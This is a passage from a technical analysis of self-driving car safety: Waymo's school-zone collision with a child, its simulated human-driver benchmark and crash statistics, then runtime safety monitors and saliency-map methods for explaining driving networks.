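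Someone still has to decide when the surprising event started. On 24th Street, it could have started when the top of the girl's head appeared past the Suburban, or slightly later, when it became clear she would not stop. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgement.

After the response time has passed, the simulated driver takes evasive action. Waymo simulates three options (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best result, whereas a real driver would have to pick one and might pick badly. Waymo makes the model stricter or more lenient only by changing the response time, not how it brakes or steers. If the simulation ends in a collision with a pedestrian, a formula estimates the probability of serious injury from the impact speed. Waymo counts the result as a serious injury event if that probability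 is at least 10 percent for an adult or 1.5 percent for a child.

The main evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark comes from reconstructed fatal crashes. Kusano and colleagues report that Scanlon and colleagues (2022) substituted the model for the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and that it prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. This suggests that the model drives better in an emergency than many of the drivers in those crashes did, but it doesn't show that the model can predict, to within a few miles per hour, how fast an attentive driver would have been going when they hit one particular child.

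In some ways, the model is a strict standard for Waymo's car. Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, write that no human driver performs at NIEON's level, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. A typical driver on 24th Street would probably have done worse than the model. The UN regulation of 2026 also uses a competent human driver as its standard, so the idea is not unique to Waymo.

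### Checking the 14 mph

Waymo published the three speeds but not the model's response time, its braking force or the distance to the girl. The speeds are still enough for a rough check. Under constant braking, a car's braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of its speeds before and after. That difference is 253 for the Waymo car (17² − 6²) and 93 for the model driver (17² − 14²). If both braked equally hard, the model driver had a little over a third of the car's braking distance.

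At 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, the model driver would brake for about 4 feet before impact and the car for nearly 11 feet. At 17 mph, a car covers the 7-foot difference in just over a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car began to brake about a quarter of a second before an attentive human would have. That is believable, because the software monitors the road continuously and doesn't need time to move a foot from one pedal to the other.

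The 14 mph estimate is less certain than it looks. By the same arithmetic, a driver who braked a tenth of a second sooner than the model would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who braked a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. Attentive people surely differ by more than that, so Waymo should have given a range. Peer review of the method doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the result also depends on the inputs Waymo chose for this collision.

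### Should the car have been going more slowly?

A bigger problem is that Waymo placed its model human driver "in this same situation", which presumably means at 17 mph, with the girl about to appear. The comparison therefore replaces the driver but keeps everything else, including the speed that Waymo's software had chosen. It works this way because Waymo built the test for what it calls the responder role, in which a driver has to react to another person's surprising action. But NHTSA is asking about caution, which a driver has to exercise before anything surprising happens.

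The approach speed made a large difference. The first two rows of the table give Waymo's figures. The other rows are rough calculations that assume the car brakes at a constant 0.8 g, a human takes between half a second and one second to respond, and the girl appears when the car is the same distance away.

| Driver | Approach speed (mph) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 | Under 6 |
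| Attentive human | 17 | About 14 |
| Attentive human | 15 | 8 to 10 |
| Attentive human | 12 | Stops in time |
| Waymo's car | 15 | Stops in time |

The last row can be calculated from the reported speeds alone, assuming the car brakes equally hard from the same point. The distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from almost 16 mph, so at 15 mph it would probably not have hit the girl. An attentive human who approached at about 14 mph would have hit her no harder than Waymo's car did, despite responding more slowly.

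These calculations leave out the time brakes take to reach full force. They also ignore the girl's movement, which would probably have helped a slower car avoid her. She came from the car's left and was already near its right headlight when it hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

The NTSB places the collision in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concludes that the car had probably been speeding moments before. The published facts are consistent with that but don't establish it. If the car braked at 0.8 g, it began braking about 30 feet past the boundary, and it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with very gentle acceleration. It had recently turned at a stop sign and was entering a faster zone, so it might well have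 been accelerating. Its speed log would show whether it had exceeded 15 mph before the boundary.

Even if the car obeyed both limits, it may not have been careful enough. The risk from the queue and from children on their way to school didn't fall when the limit rose to 25 mph. A person who had just let someone out at the school gate would know that any of the waiting vehicles might have a child in it. The theory behind Waymo's model supports this objection, since it defines surprise in terms of what the driver expected. A cautious driver who expects a child to run out is less surprised when it happens and may already have slowed down, whereas NIEON represents only a driver who is watching the road.

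Driving software can take such precautions too, for example by using a map of blind spots like Autoware's. Waymo has not said publicly whether its car treated the gaps in the queue as blind spots, and it did not discuss the approach speed in its statement on the collision. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and sets speeds in them, how its cars recognize children and groups of children, and what simulations it had run of the collision. It also requested the same kind of annotated video as in the school bus investigation. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy.

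Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The same rough calculation supports him, since an attentive driver going at the permitted 25 mph would have had no time to brake. But this shows only that the Waymo car did better than a lawful driver who took no extra care.

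A fairer simulation would start earlier, perhaps when the car turned onto 24th Street. Waymo would need recordings of careful drivers passing a school at drop-off time, and could then set the model driver's speed within the range recorded. If most of those drivers also drove at 17 mph, Waymo's defence would be much stronger.

### Crash rates for the whole fleet

Waymo also defends its cars by citing their overall record. It says they have 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a November 2026 report from the news aggregator Head Topics. By Waymo's count, the fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The report doesn't give the number of those miles covered by the comparison, the number of crashes included or the margin of error.

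Serious crashes are rare, and the fewer there are to count, the less precisely a reduction can be estimated. Suppose, using invented counts, that human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had five. The reduction is 95 percent, and allowing for chance (with a 95 percent confidence interval) the true figure could be between about 88 and 98 percent. If the counts were 20 and one, the reduction would still be 95 percent, but the true figure could be as low as 72 percent. Either result would be impressive, but the second would be much weaker evidence of how safe the cars are.

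Crashes of all kinds are more numerous but harder to compare. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), published in early October. Waymo put more cars on the road in 2025, so without the miles driven, the counts don't show whether the cars became safer. More than 80 percent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of the 186 the Waymo car was stationary. The newspaper also describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

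Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report many of its own. Kusano and colleagues note that crash databases undercount certain types of collision. A simple comparison of all crashes can therefore make Waymo look worse than it is. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, so they are a better basis for comparison, though there are fewer of them.

Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times caution that the data so far reflect limited operating conditions. Robotaxis drive in chosen areas, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of 2026. It would be unfair to compare them with an average for human drivers that includes rural highways and icy roads. That average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it is worthwhile, since those drivers are on the road too, but it would not show that the car was careful, which is what NHTSA is asking.

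A low average crash rate can also hide a repeated mistake. None of Waymo's illegal passes of school buses is known to have injured anyone, so they added nothing to its rate of serious crashes. The same is true of two other failures that Head Topics describes. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on the road that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo cars also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. In each case, the company needed to correct the decision however well the fleet was doing overall.

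In describing Waymo's own testing method, Kusano and colleagues reject a single score for all scenarios because good overall results could hide bad ones in a particular kind of conflict. They require the software to do at least as well as the model driver within each group of similar scenarios, but consider it impractical to require that it do better every time. By that standard, one collision is weak evidence of how well the software drives near schools, whether the car did better or worse than the model driver.

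Assessing how Waymo's cars behave near schools would require data on many drives past schools, including those on which no child ran into the road. NHTSA has asked how many times each car has driven through a school zone and how many passengers it has picked up or dropped off there. The assessment would also require the cars' speeds on those drives and the speeds of careful human drivers on the same streets at the same time of day.

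## Safety monitors that run while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks a self-driving car's decisions during the drive. Usually, a complex planner proposes a trajectory, and a simpler component, the checker, accepts it, restricts it (for example by capping the acceleration), or overrides it with a fallback such as a controlled stop. Autoware's trajectory validator takes the checker's position in this arrangement. *Argus*, a framework for end-to-end models published in 2025, also monitors planned trajectories and intervenes when it detects a hazard.

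A separate checker is attractive because recognizing a bad path through traffic is much easier than finding a good one. Engineers cannot verify a large planning network by reading it, but a checker that only compares the planned path with the positions of other road users can be short enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct.

How much a checker could prevent depends on why planners fail. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions of two end-to-end models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. In about 96 percent of them, the model had detected the road user it hit. A checker using the same detections would therefore have had data on that road user in nearly every case.

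Detection alone isn't enough to prevent a crash. In Tempe, Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg early but kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. A checker that relied on those predictions would not have flagged a problem until 1.5 seconds before impact.

### Mobileye's safe following distance

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to proving safety by driving a lot of miles. By their figures, human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, so showing that a car is as safe takes about 30 million miles. Showing that it is a thousand times safer takes 30 billion, and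 any change to the planning software restarts the count. A clean record can also be luck, because a car that causes one fatal accident per million hours on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a million hours without one.

RSS turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a machine can check. The first rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

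d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking the front car is assumed to apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

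Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The four terms give a safe distance of 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which the rear car covers in 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s.

If the gap shrinks below 43 metres, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² for the first half second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The checker can treat every nearby car separately and apply the strictest limit, which keeps the computation small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)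 calls this kind of scheme a control envelope, because the planner can choose any action while the distances are safe.

The 43 metres depend heavily on the assumptions. In the table, each row changes one value of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 34.8 |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 |
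| Front car is travelling at 15 m/s | 54.1 |
| Response time is 1 second | 62.6 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68.2 |

The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake, so someone has to choose a value. A high value covers more cases but makes the car keep a longer gap and obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because they determine which mistakes by others a driver must allow for. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 5 metres less and the proof no longer holds. The cars would usually still not crash, because the rear car can normally brake much harder than 4 m/s².

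Perception errors are more serious. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 15 m/s, the checker approves a gap that is 11 metres too short. If they miss the front car altogether, the checker cannot apply the formula to it. Mobileye treats sensing errors separately and proposes reducing them by having at least two independent sensing subsystems detect every object. The theorem covers planning, so a real car's safety also depends on how good its sensors are.

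RSS also covers only collisions for which the car would be responsible. It has no rule about stopped school buses. Its rule about limited visibility does apply to the queue of cars in Santa Monica, but how much it would have slowed Waymo's car depends on the speed assumed in the checker for a hidden child who might run out.

RSS is an excellent source of explanations. When the checker brakes, the explanation might be that the gap was 31 metres and the rule required 43. That is the actual cause of the braking, and anyone with the log can redo the calculation. RSS doesn't explain why the planner had let the gap shrink.

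### SelfOracle and unfamiliar images

Engineers can't write a rule for every way a neural network might fail, so learned failure predictors estimate whether the network is in a situation it handles badly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) presented SelfOracle, an early and influential predictor of this kind.

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image. The autoencoder is trained on camera frames from normal driving, so it rebuilds similar frames well but does badly on unfamiliar ones, such as a road at night in heavy rain. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt frames, and treats a high error as a sign that the driving network may be unable to handle the scene.

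The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and used the curve to find the error threshold that matched it. In one example, the average error is about 0.038, and allowing false alarms on 1 percent of frames gives a threshold of about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

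The tests of SelfOracle used a simple driving simulator with three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including rain, snow, fog and darkness. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. In the best-known result, it predicted 77 percent of these failures (405 of 526). The paper's introduction pairs that figure with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6 percent. Only 28 percent of the alarms in the altered conditions came before a failure. A stricter threshold reduced the false-alarm rate in normal driving to 0.2 percent but also lowered detection to 56 percent.

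The paper also reports predicting failures up to six seconds ahead. The researchers warn that this may be partly because they made the weather worse gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car failed.

According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it has no access to the driving network and shares only training images with it. SelfOracle may raise an alarm over an unfamiliar scene that is easy to drive through, or miss a hazard in one that looks familiar. It also can't explain an alarm beyond reporting that the image was unusual.

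### One false alarm in a hundred

Suppose a monitor checks each ten-second window of driving and raises a false alarm in one of every hundred safe windows. In ten hours, or 3,600 windows, it raises 36 false alarms. If the car gets into real trouble once in that time and the monitor catches it, 36 of the 37 alarms are false.

With three-second windows, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent comes to about 550 false alarms in ten hours of normal driving, or nearly one a minute. The stricter setting reduces this to about 24 but misses 44 percent of the failures.

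Whether false alarms matter depends on what the alarm does. Saving a few seconds of video for an engineer does almost no harm. Sending every alarm to remote assistance would overwhelm the staff, and braking hard at every alarm would injure passengers and make rear-end collisions more likely. Uber added a one-second delay before braking to try to cope with false alarms.

An operator might tolerate one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours. With ten-second windows, that means at most one false alarm in 360,000 windows. Demonstrating such a rate takes about a million windows, or 3,000 hours, of safe driving without a false alarm. Studies of learned monitors typically use hundreds or thousands of examples, so even a perfect score in one of them would not show that a monitor meets this rate.

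The fallback also has to be safer than the plan it replaces. *RESCUE* (2026), which is about robots, not cars, argues for testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger, because correctly predicting a failure helps little if the intervention doesn't prevent it. For example, a Cruise car detected that it had been in a collision, then carried out a prescribed manoeuvre that dragged a woman along the road.

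### Predictors since SelfOracle

Many newer monitors use uncertainty instead of reconstruction error. A common method runs several networks on the same scene and measures how much their answers differ. This fails when all the networks make the same mistake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test in which a person partly hid a stop sign from a human-controlled test car travelling at 25 mph, and all the perception models missed the sign. Because the models agreed, this method would have measured low uncertainty.

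Another approach is to predict a range of future positions for other road users and brake if the probability of a collision is too high. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tests such a predictor with a braking threshold of 10 percent. The predictor caused needless braking in 6.5 percent of cases, half as often as the comparison model, and switched between braking and not braking less than half as often. Both models missed about a third of the collisions.

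Developers have also tried to predict failures from a driving network's internal numbers, which may contain signs of trouble that the output doesn't show. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this idea on VAD, an end-to-end model. They counted a plan as a failure if it was off by more than two metres on average. They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

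A monitor that read VAD's internal numbers scored 0.868. A monitor that had only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal numbers brought no clear improvement. Because the researchers defined failure in terms of the planned path, a monitor with access to that path had an unfair advantage. They repeated the test with other kinds of failure, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, and again found no clear benefit from the internal numbers.

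If the result holds for commercial systems, someone outside the company could build a useful failure predictor from a log of the car's motion and plans, without access to the developer's neural network. The result covers only the features and models tested, and a better way of reading the network's internal numbers might still predict failures better than the log does.

World models, which generate video of what might happen next, are another possible check. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them may rarely generate one. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a model that, half a second before impact, generated a collision in 86 percent of accident scenes. It did so in 8 percent of futures for routine clips from a related dataset and in at most 1 percent for a standard driving dataset. At 20 m/s, half a second leaves the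 car 10 metres, which is enough to soften the impact but not to stop.

### Language models as judges

Some scenes are strange even though every object in them is familiar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A self-driving car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The car had identified the lights correctly, but they weren't controlling any traffic. The paper proposes giving a language model a description of the scene and asking it what might confuse the car.

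Such a monitor depends on how well the scene is described. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) pairs a fast anomaly detector with a slower language model and a fallback planner. It reports that in driving scenes, the anomaly detector needed a fairly large model, with around seven billion parameters, and perfect descriptions to make up for the object detector's mistakes. A variant that worked directly from images raised false alarms at scenes that merely looked new.

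The most detailed recent test is in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor checks whether the car did the right thing, since an odd scene isn't a failure if the car handles it well. A vision-language model is given a short video clip that ends before the outcome, and outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this answer with what the car did. In one example, the model correctly identifies a stop sign as a picture on a billboard and outputs "continue", but the car brakes from 45 mph to a standstill, so the monitor flags it.

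On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms in 125 clips of correct driving. A simpler version, which classified each whole clip in one step, detected 59 and raised nine false alarms. In a closely related run, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the errors most likely to cause a crash.

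It is also far too slow to control a car. The median time for a verdict in that related run was 46.9 seconds on a data-center processor, during which a car at 20 m/s travels over 900 metres. A faster computer wouldn't remove the delay entirely, because the monitor has to observe the car's action before judging it. The monitor would be more useful for finding suspicious episodes in recordings, where an engineer could start from its written answer.

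Language models can also compare a driving model's plan with the reason the model gives for it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) did this in simulation for 100 plans from NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5, and ran other monitors on the same plans. Nine of the plans were unsafe.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model comparing plan and stated reason (best result) | 7 | 18 |
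| Two-second proximity rule | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 |

SelfOracle did much worse here than in its original test. Its variational version predicted 77 percent of failures in 2019 but caught none of the nine here, even though Yu and colleagues had retrained it for the new simulator. Most of the drop is probably because bad weather is visible in the camera image, while a bad plan on an ordinary road is not.

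Nine unsafe plans are too few for a firm ranking. The language model also had an easier task than it would have in traffic, because the researchers had removed the 50 plans whose stated reasons were false, unsafe or incoherent. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the model flagged seven. It also raised false alarms on a fifth of the safe plans, a high rate for a car that makes a new plan ten times a second.

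### Sensors, design limits and traffic rules

The simplest monitors check whether the equipment works, for example whether camera frames arrive on time, whether lidar and radar roughly agree, and whether the brakes respond. Waymo (2020) lists fault detection under the hardware of its cars, separately from their driving behaviour. A check like this stopped the Cruise car that was dragging a person in San Francisco, although the software had mistaken the trapped person for a mechanical fault.

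Equipment checks can't detect bad decisions made by working equipment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no hardware faults or software bugs can still crash because its decision-making logic is unsafe. In the Tempe crash, the system reported no sensor faults.

A second group of checks compares the current conditions with the operational design domain. Some limits, such as approved roads and hours, can be checked with only a map and a clock. Tesla could have used such a check to block Autopilot on the road in Key Largo. Checking other limits requires perception. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had the relevant information but did not stop in response.

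The right limits also differ from car to car. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that a car tuned for congested streets fails in different ways from one tuned for country highways, so a general-purpose language model needs information about the strengths and weaknesses of the car it monitors.

Traffic rules are harder to check because they have exceptions. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that stores the objects in a scene and their relations in a knowledge graph, a type of database, and applies rules with priorities. By default, the car has right of way at an intersection. A red light overrides that default, and an approaching emergency vehicle overrides both if it is less than 20 metres from the intersection or is expected to enter within ten seconds.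 The checker uses the rules that take priority to map the risk around the car. If the learned planner's path crosses too much risk, a second planner takes over and uses the same map to find a safer path.

The researchers simulated other vehicles, including emergency vehicles, running a red light. Adding the checker and the second planner cut collisions by 89 percent compared with the learned planner alone, and the car also followed the special right-of-way rules better. The second planner drives less like a human, which the researchers accept in a safety system. But they tested only variations of one situation and had written the right-of-way rules for it, so the result is weak evidence of how the checker would perform elsewhere.

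The simulator gave the checker information that a real car would not be given: the exact speed of every vehicle, its lane, and whether it was an emergency vehicle. Recognizing an ambulance in traffic may be harder than applying the rule about it. Similarly, a rule against passing a stopped school bus is easy to write, but recognizing when it applies may be harder. On East Oltorf Street, Waymo's car contacted a remote agent to find out whether the bus's signals were active. A checker with the same uncertainty would have helped only if its rule kept the car stopped until the uncertainty was resolved.

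### What Waymo and Mobileye claim

Waymo says that its cars have a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories from its learned planner. It has not published how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often those rejections are mistaken, or what the car does after one. The layer's existence and quality are therefore the company's own claims. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo described its design to the public to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets.

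Mobileye's claim is easier to examine because anyone can check the mathematics of its public proof or object to the assumptions. But the proof can't show whether a particular car applies the rules correctly, which values its maker chose, or how often its sensors give the checker wrong distances.

The main unknown about Waymo's validation layer is how separate it is from the model whose plans it checks. Waymo says the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these signals or on the model's list of objects, one error could produce a dangerous plan and also prevent the layer from detecting the danger.

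Even a small overlap between the planner's errors and the checker's would let through many more dangerous paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and a checker misses one dangerous path in a hundred. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million hours. If one dangerous path in ten comes from a perception error that also makes the checker miss it, one gets through about every 92,000 hours. To find out which case applies to its cars, Waymo would have to feed the system scenes with known perception errors, such as a deleted pedestrian, and count how many of the resulting plans the checker still rejects.

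## Reading reasons out of a driving network

Researchers mostly use feature attribution to find out why an end-to-end model planned a particular path. This method gives each part of the input a score for how much it affected the output. The result is usually a heat map over the camera image, with bright colors on the parts that are supposed to have mattered.

### Attention maps and the masking test

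*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early attempt to explain a driving network's decisions. The network, trained to steer from the video of a single front camera, divides the image into a 10-by-20 grid and computes an attention weight for each cell. The weights add up to one, and the network multiplies each cell's features by its weight before calculating the steering. Plotting the weights as colors gives an attention map. The attention step did not make the steering worse. On one set of recordings, the average error was about 2.5 degrees with or without it.

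An attention map shows which cells the network passed on to its later layers, but not what those layers did with them. For example, Kim and Canny's network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To find which regions mattered, Kim and Canny grouped the bright cells into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the original image, and measured how much worse the network then predicted the steering. They kept the blobs that made a difference and removed the rest as spurious, which was 62 percent of the blobs on one set of recordings and 58 percent on another.

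Suppose a network steers 4.0 degrees to the left to pass a parked van. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Region covered | Share of attention | Steering to the left (degrees) | Change (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 | – |
| Van | 40% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Tree | 30% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Left lane line | 15% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Right lane line | 15% | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Both lane lines | 30% | 1.9 | 2.1 |

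If the engineer covers one region at a time and keeps those that change the steering by at least half a degree, only the van stays on the map. Dropping the tree is right, because covering it barely changes the steering even though it receives 30 percent of the attention. Dropping the lane lines is a mistake. The network can work out its position from either line, so covering one changes the steering little, but covering both changes it by 2.1 degrees. Kim and Canny tested their blobs one at a time, so some of those they discarded may have been redundant evidence like the lane lines.

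The cover can also distort the result. A black patch on the road is unusual, and the network may be responding to the patch rather than to the loss of what was under it.

Attention maps are not always readable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving network, produced "vague and verbose attention maps" that did not make the model easier to understand.

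### Gradient heat maps

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. Software can calculate the gradient of the steering angle for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, which is much faster than covering regions of the image one by one. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Dimming a red light slightly may not alter the car's plan, even if removing the light would send the car through the junction.

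Grad-CAM, a popular version of this method, works on a late layer of the network, whose many small maps each respond to a different visual pattern. It weights each map by how strongly the output responds to it, adds the maps together and stretches the result over the image.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to a model that doesn't drive. From one dashcam image, the model chooses among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". The researchers compared its choices with human labels on 4,548 test images, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The model scored 0.551 for reasons, the best of the models compared, but its 0.710 for actions was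 below the 0.734 of two older models.

The F1 score was 0.487 when the researchers required both the action and the reason to be right. They describe this as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73 percent of cases, but an F1 score is not a share of cases. The "correct" reason is the one a human annotator considered sensible, which may not be what produced the model's choice.

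One of their examples shows how a heat map can mislead. In a rainy scene, the model correctly listed an obstacle on the left, and the heat map highlighted it, but the model chose to turn left. Someone who saw only the heat map would think the model had taken the obstacle into account. Each map gives equal weight to the action and the reason, so the bright area may have influenced the listed reason but not the action.

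### Sensible maps from random networks

The main objection to heat maps is that they can look sensible without reflecting the network's computation. People expect a heat map to highlight lane lines, cars and signs. These all have sharp edges, so a method that only traced edges would highlight them too, whatever the network had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. For example, if the output is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, and the map shows that x₁ matters more. If random weights change the formula to 0.4x₁ + 2x₂, the map should show that x₂ matters more. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels and checked whether its maps differed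 from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. The others produced very similar pictures whether or not the network had learned anything useful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the random-weights test to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to driving, and one of the detectors failed.

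*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images and the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, two gradient methods highlighted the correct object and passed. Failing on one task therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing also proves little, since a map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight the wrong part of a scene. Hosseini Azad and colleagues go too far when they write that Grad-CAM passes published tests and so "provides true interpretability".

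Deletion and insertion tests check the map of a particular image. In a deletion test, software removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and records how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer falls. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second. Both tests need a control, such as a random pixel order. In an example from outside driving, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that removing pixels in Grad-CAM order made the network's confidence fall about 2.6 times as fast as random removal. This shows that the map carried some information about which pixels mattered to the network, but random order is a weak control.

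### Masking in current planners

A modern planner may take in images from six cameras and output a path several seconds long, so there are many more regions to cover and no single steering angle to compare. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted masking to this setting. Their method divides all six images into small regions and searches for the set of regions that best explains the planned path. With equal weights, the score of a set is:

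score = (change in the path when the set is covered) − (change in the path when everything else is covered)

The first term is large if the planner depends on the set, and the second is small if the set is enough on its own. This can fix the problem with the lane lines. In the invented example, suppose that covering the van and both lines together changes the steering by 3.7 degrees, while leaving only those three visible changes it by 0.1. Their joint score is 3.6. If the figures for the van alone are 3.2 and 1.5, it scores only 1.7, so the search is likely to add the lines.

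Trying every possible set of regions would take far too long, so the search ranks large groups of neighbouring regions first, then the regions within each group. Yang and colleagues tested it on three research planners, using recorded city driving from the public dataset nuScenes. They compared it with RISE, an older method that covers regions at random.

| Planner | Insertion (higher is better): new method / RISE | Deletion (lower is better): new method / RISE | Minutes per plan: new method / RISE |
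|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 4.5 / 5.3 |
| UniAD | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.34 | 21.2 / 25.7 |
| GenAD | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.25 | 2.9 / 3.4 |

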